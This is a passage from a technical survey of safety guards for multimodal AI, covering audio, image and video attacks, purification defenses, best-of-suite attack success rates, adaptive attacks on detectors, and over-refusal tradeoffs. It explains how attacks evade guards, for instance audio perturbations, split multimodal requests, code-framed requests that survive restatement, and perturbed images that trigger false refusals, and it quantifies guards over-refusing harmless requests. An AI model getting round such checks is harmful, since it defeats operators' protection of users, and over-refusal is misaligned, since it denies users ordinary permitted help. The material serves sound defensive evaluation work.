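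The two papers mostly use different benchmarks, so the rows aren't directly comparable. OmniGuard does worst on audio. GuardReasoner-Omni's audio average looks high partly because it includes two sets of openly harmful requests, on which it scored almost 100%. On MuTox, a dataset of toxic and ordinary speech, both guards have an F1 below 50%.

A weak teacher may explain part of OmniGuard's result. Kimi-Audio, the model that wrote its audio critiques, has only 7 billion parameters and scored 37.5% on MuTox. But GuardReasoner-Omni, which had a different audio teacher and was trained on MuTox examples, still reached only 45.4%.

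Zhu and colleagues also trained versions of the guard that each left out one type of input. The version trained without audio had an F1 of 65.1% on audio, about the same as the 64.6% average for versions trained with it. The guard evidently learned little from recordings that it couldn't have learned from text, images and video. It may be relying mostly on the spoken words, in which case using audio instead of a transcript helps less than the guard's design suggests.

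For live voice chat, a much smaller classifier may be more practical. Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) describes one that the gaming company trained on 279,000 hours of labeled speech. Its internal system has 320 million parameters and handles 10,000 requests a second at peak. The open version catches 61% of violations while flagging 1% of harmless speech. If 100 of 10,000 clips broke the rules, it would catch 61 of them and wrongly flag 99 harmless ones. That is accurate enough to warn speakers, but probably not to ban them automatically.

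### When the recording carries an attack

An optimized perturbation to a recording can corrupt its transcript before a text guard receives it. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) changed recordings by at most 0.1% of the maximum amplitude, which raised the share of words that a small version of Whisper got wrong from 5.3% to 38.5%. Random noise of the same size had no effect.

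One defense was to pass the recordings through neural codecs, networks that compress sound into a short list of codes and rebuild it from them. The best codec cut the error rate to 8.9%, compared with 19.2% for Opus, a conventional compression format. On a second recognizer, wav2vec 2.0, the attack raised errors only to 10.1%, and Opus raised them further to 16.7%. An operator should therefore check how compression affects the recognizer in use.

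The codecs looked best at medium compression, but only against attackers who didn't account for them. BPDA, the approximation that had made image purifiers look stronger than they were, did the same for the codecs. When Prescott and colleagues replaced BPDA with a smooth approximation of how the codec picks its codes, the advantage of medium compression largely disappeared.

Diffusion purification also works on sound. AudioPure adds noise to the waveform and then removes it, as DiffPure does with pixels. One use is in speaker verification, which checks a claimed identity by voice. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026), an attack raised the error rate of an unprotected system from 1.25% to 69.35%.

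Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, use light cleaning to decide which recordings need heavier cleaning. Their program lightly cleans each recording and compares the deepfake detector's scores before and after. A large change suggests an attack, so the program cleans that recording more heavily. It uses the original versions of the other recordings, which preserves the faint traces that reveal synthetic speech. They report that the method still works against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker has to find a perturbation that keeps the score steady under light cleaning, much as with CIDER. Outsiders have had only about two months to look for one.

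These tests cover speech recognition, speaker verification and deepfake detection. Jailbreaking a multimodal model is a different kind of attack, so an operator can't assume that the same cleaning would stop a recording optimized for it.

### Checking a spoken answer while the model produces it

A chatbot can hold back a written answer until a guard has checked all of it, but in a spoken conversation the wait would create an awkward silence. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a different approach for the voice models the company launched in July. These models listen and speak at the same time, and the system checks both the user's speech and the generated answer during the conversation. If it detects a problem, it can steer or interrupt the answer, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call.

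When a check interrupts an answer, the user may already have heard part of it. How much depends on the check's delay, and the card gives neither the delay nor the error rate. OpenAI's red teamers tested the models without the system-level safeguards, so their findings don't measure these checks either.

Many speech models write text first and then turn it into sound, so a text guard can check the words before they are spoken. The model in *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) produces at most one text token for every 80 milliseconds of audio, and a second component generates the sound from that text. Each 80-millisecond frame has to be fully processed within 80 milliseconds, or the delay keeps growing. AudioGuard takes about 18 times that long to check one recording, so it would have to run alongside the conversation and interrupt late.

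*SentGuard* (2026) checks text one sentence at a time while the model continues writing, and releases only sentences that pass. Checking every token would allow earlier action, but fragments are hard to judge and the guard would have to run constantly. Checking whole sentences still delays speech. At 80 milliseconds per token, a 20-token sentence takes at least 1.6 seconds to write, so the user would wait at least that long to hear the first word. Later sentences needn't add a pause if the guard checks each one while the previous one plays.

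The guard in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) estimates from the beginning of an answer whether the rest is likely to be harmful. It stopped more harmful answers in time than a comparable guard that looks for the point where the harm begins. Early prediction suits speech because a program can't take back words the user has heard. But it can also lead the guard to cut off an answer that would have been harmless, so an operator should count interrupted harmless conversations separately.

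Text checks miss problems in the voice itself. A model can speak a harmless sentence in a real person's voice without their consent, a risk the GPT-4o system card lists as unauthorized voice generation. Detecting it requires a classifier that runs on the generated audio, such as AudioGuard's waveform branch.

### Generated audio and video

Newer video generators accept any mix of text, images, sound and video as a request, so an attacker can spread a harmful idea across several harmless-looking inputs. In *MULTI2AV-SAFETY*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) built 11,024 attacks covering all 11 combinations of two or more input types. The attacks produced the intended harmful video 92% of the time on LTX-2, an open generator, and 34% of the time on Seedance 2.0, a commercial service with its own safeguards.

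They also tested guards that screen the request before generation. Guards that accept only some input types caught between 10% and 60% of the attacks. The table covers three guards that accept every input type, including the team's own, PerceptGuard. "Adversarial" attacks use optimized text or altered speech, and "split" attacks divide an event into fragments that are harmless until put in order.

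| Guard | All attacks caught (%) | Openly harmful | Jailbreaks | Adversarial | Split | Harmless requests flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, no guard training | 61.4 | 73.8 | 39.3 | 52.3 | 48.8 | 10.2 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni, 3B | 71.5 | 85.9 | 51.0 | 50.0 | 52.1 | 24.0 |
| PerceptGuard, 3B | 86.1 | 85.4 | 83.1 | 94.9 | 91.7 | 8.6 |

Harmful material can be harder to detect when harmless material accompanies it. When Jiang and colleagues added harmless inputs to a single harmful one, the share of harmful cases that GuardReasoner-Omni caught fell from 73% to 56%.

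PerceptGuard's training addresses this problem by scoring the whole request and each of its parts. If the parts are harmless but the combination is harmful, the score for the whole should be at least 0.2 higher than that of any part. If one part is harmful, adding harmless ones should lower the score by no more than 0.05. If the parts and their combination are all harmless, combining them should raise the score by no more than 0.05. PerceptGuard is also trained to identify the type of attack and write an explanation, but it can give a score without generating any text, which avoids most of the delay of a reasoning guard.

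A version trained only on safety labels caught 71.4% of the attacks, almost the same as GuardReasoner-Omni. Adding the rules about parts raised this to 76.2%, then adding explanations raised it to 82.2% and adding attack types to 86.1%. Some of that gain may be specific to this benchmark, because the training uses the same four attack types that Jiang and colleagues used to build it. On Omni-SafetyBench, an outside benchmark, the labels-only version caught 99.4% of harmful requests and the full version 99.1%, so the extra training did not help there.

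None of these guards checks the finished video, and checking it may be harder to automate. Jiang and colleagues had three AI models judge whether each of 32,592 generated videos was harmful, and all three agreed on only 62% of them. The models sometimes missed harm that came from the combination of picture and sound. Three human experts all agreed on 96% of the videos, so most of the videos that divided the models were clear to the experts. An operator could run two or three judges and send the videos they disagree on to a human reviewer, along with a sample of those they all pass.

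## Testing guard models against an attacker who can choose among many attacks

Most of the guard results so far are averages over a benchmark or success rates for one attack at a time. But an attacker who fails with one attack can try another, and needs only one to work. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues tested guards against this kind of attacker by writing each harmful request in eleven forms. They found that a guard can stop most attempts and still let most requests through in at least one form.

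### Best-of-suite ASR

Best-of-suite ASR is the share of harmful requests that succeed with at least one attack from a fixed set, the suite:

$$\text{best-of-suite ASR} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\;\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\; s_a(b)$$

Here $B$ is the set of requests and $\mathcal{A}$ is the suite of attacks. The value $s_a(b)$ is 1 if attack $a$ obtains a harmful answer to request $b$, and 0 otherwise. In this hypothetical example, four attacks each work on two of ten requests.

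| Attack | Requests it works on | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 20 |
| B | 3, 4 | 20 |
| C | 2, 5 | 20 |
| D | 6, 7 | 20 |
| *At least one of them* | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 70 |

The average ASR is 20%, but the best-of-suite ASR is 70%. A defense that stopped attack C completely would lower the average to 15% and protect only request 5, because attack A still works on request 2.

The gap was just as large in practice. With one guard in front of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the eleven attacks succeeded 17 to 20% of the time on average, while best-of-suite ASR was between 66% and 84%. The averages understated the success rate of an attacker who can choose among the attacks by a factor of about four. Better defenses widened the gap. In one case, the average fell to 11%, but at least one attack still succeeded on 68% of requests.

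Average ASR and best-of-suite ASR can move in opposite directions. SemanticSmooth is a defense that has the model answer several paraphrases of a request and takes a majority vote. Going from five paraphrases to ten lowered its average ASR from 23.5% to 22.0%, while its best-of-suite ASR rose from 81% to 83%. That rise could be chance, but the extra paraphrases gave no measurable protection against an attacker who can choose among the attacks.

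Adding attacks to a suite can't lower the best-of-suite ASR, so an attacker with more options would do at least as well. But the measure only describes an attacker who can try every attack, which would be harder on a service that suspends accounts after a few blocked requests.

### Five guards and two models

Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, wrote each one in five text forms and rendered it as six kinds of image. They sent these versions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, each protected by one of five guards. WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and ThinkGuard read only text, while GuardReasoner-VL also reads images.

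To measure over-refusal, they sent 300 prompts from OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that look alarming, both as text and as images. GPT-5-mini judged all the answers. It agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of answers to harmful requests, and most of its mistakes were harmful answers it labeled safe, so the true attack success rates may be somewhat higher.

Without a guard, 89% of the harmful requests succeeded on Qwen2.5-VL and 94% on InternVL3. The best guard, used alone, lowered these rates to 66% and 82%.

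### Transcribing and restating the request before the guard

Zhang and colleagues built a preprocessor that gives text-only guards a transcript of any image and gives every guard a plain version of a disguised request:

1. The VLM transcribes all the text in the image and describes everything else in one sentence. If there is no image, the program skips this step.
2. The VLM restates the request in one or two plain sentences, without answering it.
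3. The guard checks the restatement. If the guard labels it unsafe, the program returns a fixed refusal.
4. Otherwise, the VLM answers the original request, including the image.

The last step differs from ECSO, which removes the image before the model answers again.

Before transcription, the text-only guards blocked none of the image renders, except for one kind that leaves a telling phrase in the typed text. After transcription, they blocked 67 to 90%. They were weakest against the attack that scatters a request across a grid. WildGuard blocked only 29% of these requests when it read just the restatement, but 84% when it also read the raw transcript.

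Transcription also lets the guard read harmless images, and some guards block many of those. The table shows how much the block rates rose on Qwen2.5-VL when each guard received the transcript before any restating.

| Guard | Image attacks blocked (points gained) | Harmless image requests blocked (points gained) |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 84 | 69 |
| Qwen3Guard | 80 | 70 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 9 |
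| ThinkGuard | 69 | 26 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, already reads images | 17 | 28 |

Transcription raised Llama Guard 3's block rate by 70 points on attacks and 9 points on harmless traffic, and WildGuard's by 84 and 69 points. The difference seems to come from how strict each guard already is with text. Results in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, by Zhang and colleagues, imply that WildGuard blocks about 78% of alarming but harmless prompts when users type them, and Llama Guard 3 about 10%. An operator can therefore run a guard on harmless typed requests to estimate how much harmless traffic it would block after transcription.

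Restating the request helped less than transcribing it. Giving WildGuard the plain restatement instead of the raw transcript lowered the share of image attacks it blocked from 92% to about 69%, and the share of harmless requests it blocked from 69% to about 48%. For image renders, the restatement therefore mainly makes the guard more lenient.

### What remains when the attacker can choose

The preprocessor made most attacks less successful, but the attacker could switch to the ones that still worked. With the strongest guard and the preprocessor, best-of-suite ASR was still 68% on Qwen2.5-VL and 70% on InternVL3.

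Zhang and colleagues then had the guard screen the raw input as well as the restatement, and blocked the request if it flagged either. The raw input consists of the typed text and any transcript. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL:

| Guard | ASR, guard alone (%) | ASR, with preprocessor (%) | ASR, raw input screened too (%) | Over-refusal, guard alone (%) | Over-refusal, with preprocessor (%) | Over-refusal, raw input screened too (%) |
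|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77 | 68 | 43 | 48 | 62 | 83 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75 | 68 | 50 | 49 | 62 | 83 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84 | 71 | 63 | 65 | 59 | 85 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66 | 78 | 49 | 29 | 33 | 36 |
| ThinkGuard | 79 | 81 | 58 | 44 | 47 | 62 |

All ASR figures in the table are best-of-suite. For comparison, Qwen2.5-VL refuses 26% of the harmless requests without any guard.

With every guard, screening the raw input lowered ASR on both models, to between 43% and 69%, but also raised over-refusal, to as much as 85% on Qwen2.5-VL and 91% on InternVL3. InternVL3 refuses 60% of these harmless requests even without a guard, so on this test it is a poor starting point for a usable service.

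Llama Guard 3 has the best tradeoff in the table between lower attack success rate (ASR) and higher over-refusal. Compared with the guard alone, the full procedure lowered ASR by 17 points and raised over-refusal by about 7 points, but almost half of the harmful requests still succeeded.

Without raw-input screening, the preprocessor raised the attack success rate against Llama Guard 3 from 66% to 78%. The cause was CodeAttack, which presents a request as a programming task. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of these requests in their original form but only 21% after the VLM restated them, because the restatements tended to describe the code and omit the harmful content.

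CodeAttack also strongly affects the overall result. Averaged over all guards and both models, the preprocessor lowered the success rate of nine of the eleven attacks but raised CodeAttack's from 36% to 52%. When CodeAttack is excluded, nine of the ten combinations of guard and model show an improvement from the preprocessor alone that is significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but none do when it is included. A service that has no reason to accept code might therefore benefit more from the preprocessor than the overall results suggest.

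### No setting was both safe and usable

Zhang and colleagues tested 30 configurations (five guards, two models and three setups). None had a best-of-suite attack success rate (ASR) at or below 40% with over-refusal under 70%. A WildGuard configuration came closest to the ASR limit, at 43%, and reached 35% in a repeat run. Its over-refusal was above 80% both times, so it missed the over-refusal limit even when it met the ASR limit.

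Changing the settings didn't solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues tried every possible blocking threshold for the guards alone, the lowest ASR on Qwen2.5-VL was 56%, even with over-refusal as high as 60%. They also reworded the preprocessor's instructions and tested the changes on nine of the attacks. One new wording lowered best-of-suite ASR from 45% to 28% but raised over-refusal from 63.5% to 78.5%. It increased the blocking rate by 13 percentage points for attacks and 23 for harmless requests.

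The over-refusal figures are much higher than an ordinary service should expect, because OR-Bench-Hard contains only requests chosen to look alarming. *0%, 45%, or 99%* reports that WildGuard blocked about 13% of ordinary harmless prompts typed as text, and Llama Guard 3 blocked about 1%. An operator could find a usable setting on real traffic even though none appeared in this test.

The models and guards are also older open ones, and they include none of the guards released in summer 2026. All five guards screened only the request, so a guard that screened the answers might have caught some of the attacks that got through. Zhang and colleagues describe the empty region as a finding about the configurations they tested, not a proven limit.

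Each figure is uncertain by about 8 to 10 points because it is based on 100 requests. The overall pattern is more reliable. Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack tests on 100 new requests with the same settings and found no statistically significant differences from the first set after correction. ASR again fell in all ten combinations when the raw input was screened.

### Running the test without helping the guard

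An operator can run a smaller version of this test:

1. Write the same harmful requests in every form available. The toolbox from Jia and colleagues includes 13 attacks that can start from a shared set of requests. *Omni-UBench* (2026) offers 22 attack variants for testing guards, but they come from more than ten sources. Unless they share the same requests, they can't give a best-of-suite ASR.
2. Put harmless requests through the same forms, including images.
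3. For each attempt, record whether the guard blocked it, the VLM refused it, or the VLM gave a harmful answer.
4. Count the harmful requests that succeeded at least once, and the harmless ones that the system refused.

The harmless inputs have to match the attacks closely. In an early version of their test, Zhang and colleagues drew harmless requests as images but left the same words in the typed text. A text-only guard blocked 74% of these inputs. When they removed the typed words to match the image attacks, the guard blocked none.

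A more serious mistake is to show the guard the plain request behind a disguised one. Benchmarks store both versions, so a test program can easily pass along the wrong one. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of 100 disguised text requests when it received them as an attacker would send them, and the VLMs themselves refused another 34 to 44. When the program gave WildGuard the plain versions, which no deployed guard would have, it blocked 98, and attack success fell from 25–48% to 1%.

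The same mistake inflated ECSO's apparent benefit from unrelated images. When ECSO had only the attacker's version, the largest gain, on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, fell from 63 points to 3.

### Attackers who adapt to the guard

A fixed suite doesn't include attacks designed for the defense under test. Zhang and colleagues built several attackers to target their own preprocessor. The strongest revised each request up to eight times in response to refusals. It succeeded on 38% of requests in one run and 31% in another, compared with 7% for a single attempt. When the guard also screened the raw input, the rate was 25%. The VLM answered 94% of the requests in the first case, but most of the answers were harmless because the revisions had made the requests milder.

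The fixed suite of eleven known attacks was more effective than this adaptive attacker, with higher rates of 68% and 43% against the same guard and model. A determined person could combine the two approaches.

Much stronger adaptive tests exist for text. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) chose and tuned attacks for each of 12 published defenses. Most of the defenses originally had reported attack success rates near zero, and the new attacks raised most of them above 90%. Four of the defenses were detectors that label inputs, much as a guard does. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Two defenses that change the prompt had attack success rates as low as 1% on a fixed set of attacks and above 95% under adaptive attack.

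People were even more effective than the automated methods. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. In the scenarios used to compare the two, automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants as a group succeeded in all.

The detector results don't transfer directly to image guards. Most of the detectors were small text classifiers, and the attacks on them were prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an agent reads. The automated attacker also received each detector's confidence score, which an operator can keep private. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. Their results are a good reason to distrust a low ASR measured only on a fixed set of attacks.

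*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports a much better result for a text system at Anthropic that covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single attack that obtained answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. Experts had found such attacks against an earlier version, but only with considerable effort and automated tools. The new system flagged only 0.05% of production traffic.

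This success criterion is much harder for the attacker to meet than that of best-of-suite ASR, because a single attack has to work on all eight questions. Best-of-suite ASR counts a request as soon as any attack works on it, so a system could do well under this criterion and still have a high best-of-suite ASR. The narrow subject probably also helps, because a classifier that covers only a few kinds of weapon can ignore most of the harmless requests that a general guard has difficulty classifying.

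Image guards could also benefit from a design used in that work, a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries with this design, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an older version that had separate classifiers for requests and answers. That is about half the rate, though two cases are too few to establish the size of the improvement. The change makes sense because some disguised answers look harmless when read without the request.

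Adaptive tests of multimodal detectors are less common. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) introduces FlowGuard, which compares a VLM's predictions for the first word of its answer when given the text, the image or both. Attacks with high success rates were easy to detect, and constraining attacks to look normal made them succeed less often. However, the attacker optimized a stand-in for FlowGuard's score, so an attack that optimized the score itself might avoid this trade-off.

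### Harmless images that set off the guard

Attackers can also try to make a guard block harmless inputs. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, added optimized perturbations to harmless photos. These caused false alarms 78 to 84% of the time on Llama Guard 3 Vision and 70 to 86% on three other guards.

Such photos threaten availability. If someone posts them online, people who download them and ask ordinary questions about them will get refusals, and neither those users nor the operator can see anything wrong with the pictures. If the operator suspends accounts after repeated blocks, honest users could lose access altogether.

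The attacker needs the guard's weights, so open-weight guards are the most exposed. JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered Llama Guard 3 Vision's false-alarm rate only from 78% to 71%, and smoothing lowered it to 61%. Photos perturbed for one guard triggered false alarms in the others less than 4% of the time, so an operator could have an unrelated guard confirm a block before it counts against a user's account.

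## Combining the layers and counting their cost

An operator who expects both perturbed product photos and images containing harmful requests in large letters needs at least two layers, because a purifier leaves the letters readable and a guard model does not flag the photos. But each added layer increases delay and false alarms, and it may miss the same attacks as the existing layers.

### From a list of attacks to an order of layers

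1. List the attacks that someone has a reason to try on this service. A shop should expect perturbed photos from sellers, while a general chatbot should expect typed jailbreaks and requests written in images.
2. Match each attack to a layer that can detect or disrupt it, using the table below. An attack with no matching layer is a known gap.
3. Put cheap layers first unless an expensive one needs the untouched input. CIDER needs the original image because it measures what denoising changes. A guard should also get the original, since purification can blur small lettering.
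4. Decide what each alarm triggers, such as a refusal, a slower check, a caption in place of the image, or human review.
5. Run the complete system on attacks and harmless requests. Record every layer's verdict, even on requests that another layer has already blocked, so that shared misses show up.

| Defense | Perturbed image | Request written in the image | Typed jailbreak | Extra model calls | Extra delay |
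|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, blur or noise | Faint ones, if the attacker didn't plan for it | No | No | 0 | Very short |
| Diffusion purifier | Yes, but less against an adaptive attacker | No | No | 0 for one draw, several with voting | About 1 second per draw on a web page |
| JailGuard | Partly | Partly | Partly | 8 | 1 to 2 seconds |
| CIDER | Mostly, for harmful requests | No | No | 0 | Up to 350 denoising steps |
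| Caption conversion (ECSO) | Only if the answer is harmful | Yes, if the model is safer on text | Partly | 1, or 3 after an alarm | At least until the first answer is complete |
| Defensive prompt | Partly | Plain words, less often disguised ones | Often | 0 | Up to about 1 second |
| Guard on the request | Only if the request looks harmful | Yes, if it accepts images | Yes, less often if disguised | 1 | 0.1 to 7 seconds |
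| Guard on the answer | Harmful answers, not wrong choices | Yes | Yes | 1 | The same, after the answer |

The delays come from different models and hardware, so only large differences between them mean much.

### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. A guard that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones stops 900 attacks. It also stops 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless requests, so only about 4% of its alarms are right. In general, the share of correct alarms is

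$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ the share of those that the guard catches, and $f$ its false-alarm rate. Catching every attack would raise the share only to 4.8%. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%.

This limits what an alarm can reasonably trigger. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per alarm, the 20,880 alarms take 174 hours to review. Suspending accounts after three alarms would, by chance, suspend about 8% of honest users who send 50 requests each. The share could be higher among people who often send the kind of image that the guard misjudges.

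### Two guards can miss the same requests

A second guard with the same error rates could catch most of what the first one missed, or none of it, depending on how their errors overlap. The result also depends on whether the program blocks a request when either guard flags it or only when both do.

| Setup | Attacks stopped (of 1,000) | Harmless requests stopped | Correct alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
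| One guard | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3 |
| Either flags, all errors independent | 990 | 39,560 | 2.4 |
| Either flags, same misses, independent false alarms | 900 | 39,560 | 2.2 |
| Both flag, all errors independent | 810 | 400 | 67 |
| Both flag, same false alarms, independent misses | 810 | 19,980 | 3.9 |

With independent misses, blocking on either flag cuts the attacks that get through from 100 to 10. If both guards miss the same requests, all 100 still get through and the operator has doubled the false alarms for nothing. If the second guard catches half of what the first one missed, 50 get through, five times as many as multiplying the two miss rates predicts. The correct calculation is

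$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first missed})$$

Guards are likely to miss the same attacks if they have similar training data or the same limits on input. For example, two text-only guards both miss harmful words drawn as an image, so multiplying their miss rates on typed text would greatly overestimate their combined protection.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how much two safety checks overlap, one on the prompt and one on the finished image. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts written to produce forbidden pictures, and an automated grader judged that 685 broke the rules. The image check caught 598 of these and the prompt check caught 529. If the two checks' misses were independent, about 20 images would have escaped both (87 × 156 / 685), and 27 did. The checks were therefore close to independent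 on this test, probably because one examines the words and the other the picture.

The same card also shows that improving one layer can leave harder cases for the next. In thinking mode, where the generator reasons before it draws, 6.7% of images broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. But the checks missed 12.5% of those bad images, up from 3.9% in standard mode, so the share of all images that were harmful and undetected barely changed, from 0.87% to 0.84%. If the miss rate had stayed at 3.9%, that share would have been about 0.26%. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, and the model presumably did so most often with obvious requests, whose images the checks would have caught anyway.

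These figures come from a fixed set of prompts, but an attacker can search for requests that both checks miss. According to B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026), the security company Mindgard got sexualized and graphically violent pictures from ChatGPT by slightly altering a popular, harmless-looking prompt. OpenAI said it had acted on the findings.

### BlueSuffix: two purifiers and a learned suffix

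Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *BlueSuffix*, combined three components:

1. DiffPure cleans the image.
2. A language model, such as GPT-4o, checks whether the typed request hides a risk. If so, it rewrites the request to make the harm easier to recognize and refuse.
3. A small language model, GPT-2, adds a sentence or so to the end of the request, as a hint to the VLM.

The researchers trained GPT-2 with a reward of 1 when the VLM's answer was harmless and 0 when it was harmful, and penalized GPT-2 for drifting too far from its original behavior. The training attacks came from BAP, which combines a perturbed image with a reworded harmful request.

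The table gives results against BAP. The "multiplied" row shows the expected result if DiffPure and a safety prompt work independently. On LLaVA, for example, DiffPure leaves 53% of the successful attacks and the prompt leaves 46%, so together they should leave about 25% of the original 61.0% attack success rate.

| Attack success rate (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
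| No defense | 61.0 | 62.3 | 58.5 |
| DiffPure | 32.5 | 22.8 | 25.3 |
| Safety prompt | 28.4 | 21.4 | 22.7 |
| Both, multiplied | 15.1 | 7.9 | 9.8 |
| Both, measured | 11.8 | 16.1 | 19.3 |
| BlueSuffix | 4.7 | 9.4 | 6.8 |

Multiplying gave an estimate that was too pessimistic for LLaVA and too optimistic by a factor of two for the other models. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, adding the prompt sometimes seemed to do harm. With images optimized on MiniGPT-4, one attack never succeeded against DiffPure alone but succeeded on five of 40 requests (12.5%) against the combination. Five is a small number, but the combination also did slightly worse than either defense alone in the other five Gemini tests with this attack or BAP.

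Zhao and colleagues ran an ablation, removing components to see what each contributed. The text purifier and the suffix together worked better than the two purifiers without the suffix. The text purifier without the suffix sometimes produced a stronger jailbreak than the original. A suffix generator trained without the purifiers still gave good protection but did more damage to harmless requests.

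BlueSuffix lowered the share of harmless requests that LLaVA answered properly from 81.6% to 78.0%, compared with 74.0% for DiffPure plus the safety prompt. The 500 test questions came from a text-only dataset, with an image attached to each, so answering them probably depends little on the visual detail that DiffPure removes. The evaluation also omits attacks that put the request in readable words in the image. The image purifier would leave those words in place, and the text purifier would never receive them.

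The researchers attacked the whole system once, by running BAP again on the cleaned images and rewritten requests and passing the results back through BlueSuffix. The attack success rate on LLaVA rose only from 4.65% to 5.64%. But the attack didn't optimize through the purifier or average over its random noise, the techniques that broke DiffPure on classifiers, so the result is weak evidence that BlueSuffix would withstand a determined adaptive attacker.

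### CoDefend: what the added prompt contributes

*CoDefend* pairs its trained diffusion purifier with LLaMA-2 7B, which writes a short prefix for each question. The prefix is meant to help the VLM answer correctly from a cleaned image, so it mainly protects accuracy. In every test with a targeted attack, DiffPure alone reduced the attack's success rate to 0%, so any benefit CoDefend adds can be seen only in the accuracy scores.

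On attacks like those used in training, the prefix usually helped a little. BLIP-2's accuracy on questions about attacked images was 46.9% with DiffPure, 62.5% with the trained purifier, and 65.6% with the trained purifier and the prefix together. These percentages fit a test of 32 questions, in which the prefix's gain would be one more correct answer.

On unfamiliar attacks, the prefix made an older model, BLIP, worse in all three tests:

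| BLIP, correct answers (%) | No defense | DiffPure | Trained purifier | Purifier and prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAttack | 50.4 | 44.5 | 58.8 | 50.4 |
| BSA | 61.8 | 50.4 | 64.1 | 56.5 |
| Transfer attack | 53.5 | 74.8 | 89.0 | 82.7 |

An operator who tested only the complete system would have missed that the purifier did better alone. The paper reports no attack aimed at the purifier and prefix together, and it mentions a noticeable delay but gives no measurement of it.

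### What developers say they run

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes three stages of safety checks. A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies. A multimodal reasoning model then checks all text and images going into the generator, including combinations that suggest a malicious edit. The same reasoning model checks the finished image before the user sees it.

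On prompts written to produce forbidden images, the larger of two versions showed an unsafe picture 1.09% of the time and the smaller one 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. Results also varied widely by category. Among prompts that didn't lead to a safe picture, the larger version's safeguards blocked 99.4% of the sexual ones but only 78% of those about crime and other wrongdoing.

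The card doesn't report the share of harmless requests blocked or the added delay, and it omits the count of overlapping misses that made the Images 2.0 card useful. For biological risks, the Images 2.0 card says the monitor's accuracy on 772 images was comparable to that of OpenAI's text systems, but gives no accuracy figures.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety tests with combined text and images. OpenAI says it runs its safety evaluations without system-level safeguards, so these results presumably describe the model alone. OpenAI also says it trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is a sensible way to reduce the number of harmful requests that both miss, but checking whether it worked requires counting those requests.

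Smaller operators can use OpenAI's free moderation model, but it checks for fewer kinds of harm in images than in text. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories, of which only six, covering self-harm, violence and sexual content, apply to images. The categories for hate, harassment, instructions for crimes and sexual content involving minors apply to text only, so a picture of written instructions for fraud falls outside the image categories. The published accuracy scores are also for text only.

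Known images of child sexual abuse get a separate check. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* says the company compares images with a library of digital fingerprints and runs a classifier from the nonprofit Thorn on uploads to find new material. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points developers to similar tools, including a Google service that ranks images by how urgently a person should review them. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, vendors typically don't disclose how they trained such classifiers or how much material the classifiers miss, so buyers often can't compare them.

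XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation, found that 52% of outputs from Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro were safe on one benchmark, compared with 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Seedream relied on blocking, and when a request got past its filter, the picture tended to be highly toxic. Nano Banana Pro often altered a harmful prompt to produce a milder picture, which still offers some protection after a filter has failed.

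### Checking everything cheaply and a little of it carefully

Putting a lightweight guard first saves little if it can only block requests. The guard in the million-request example stops about 2% of traffic, so the next layer still has to check the other 98%. A lightweight screen saves much more when it can clear most requests and send only suspicious ones to a compute-intensive check.

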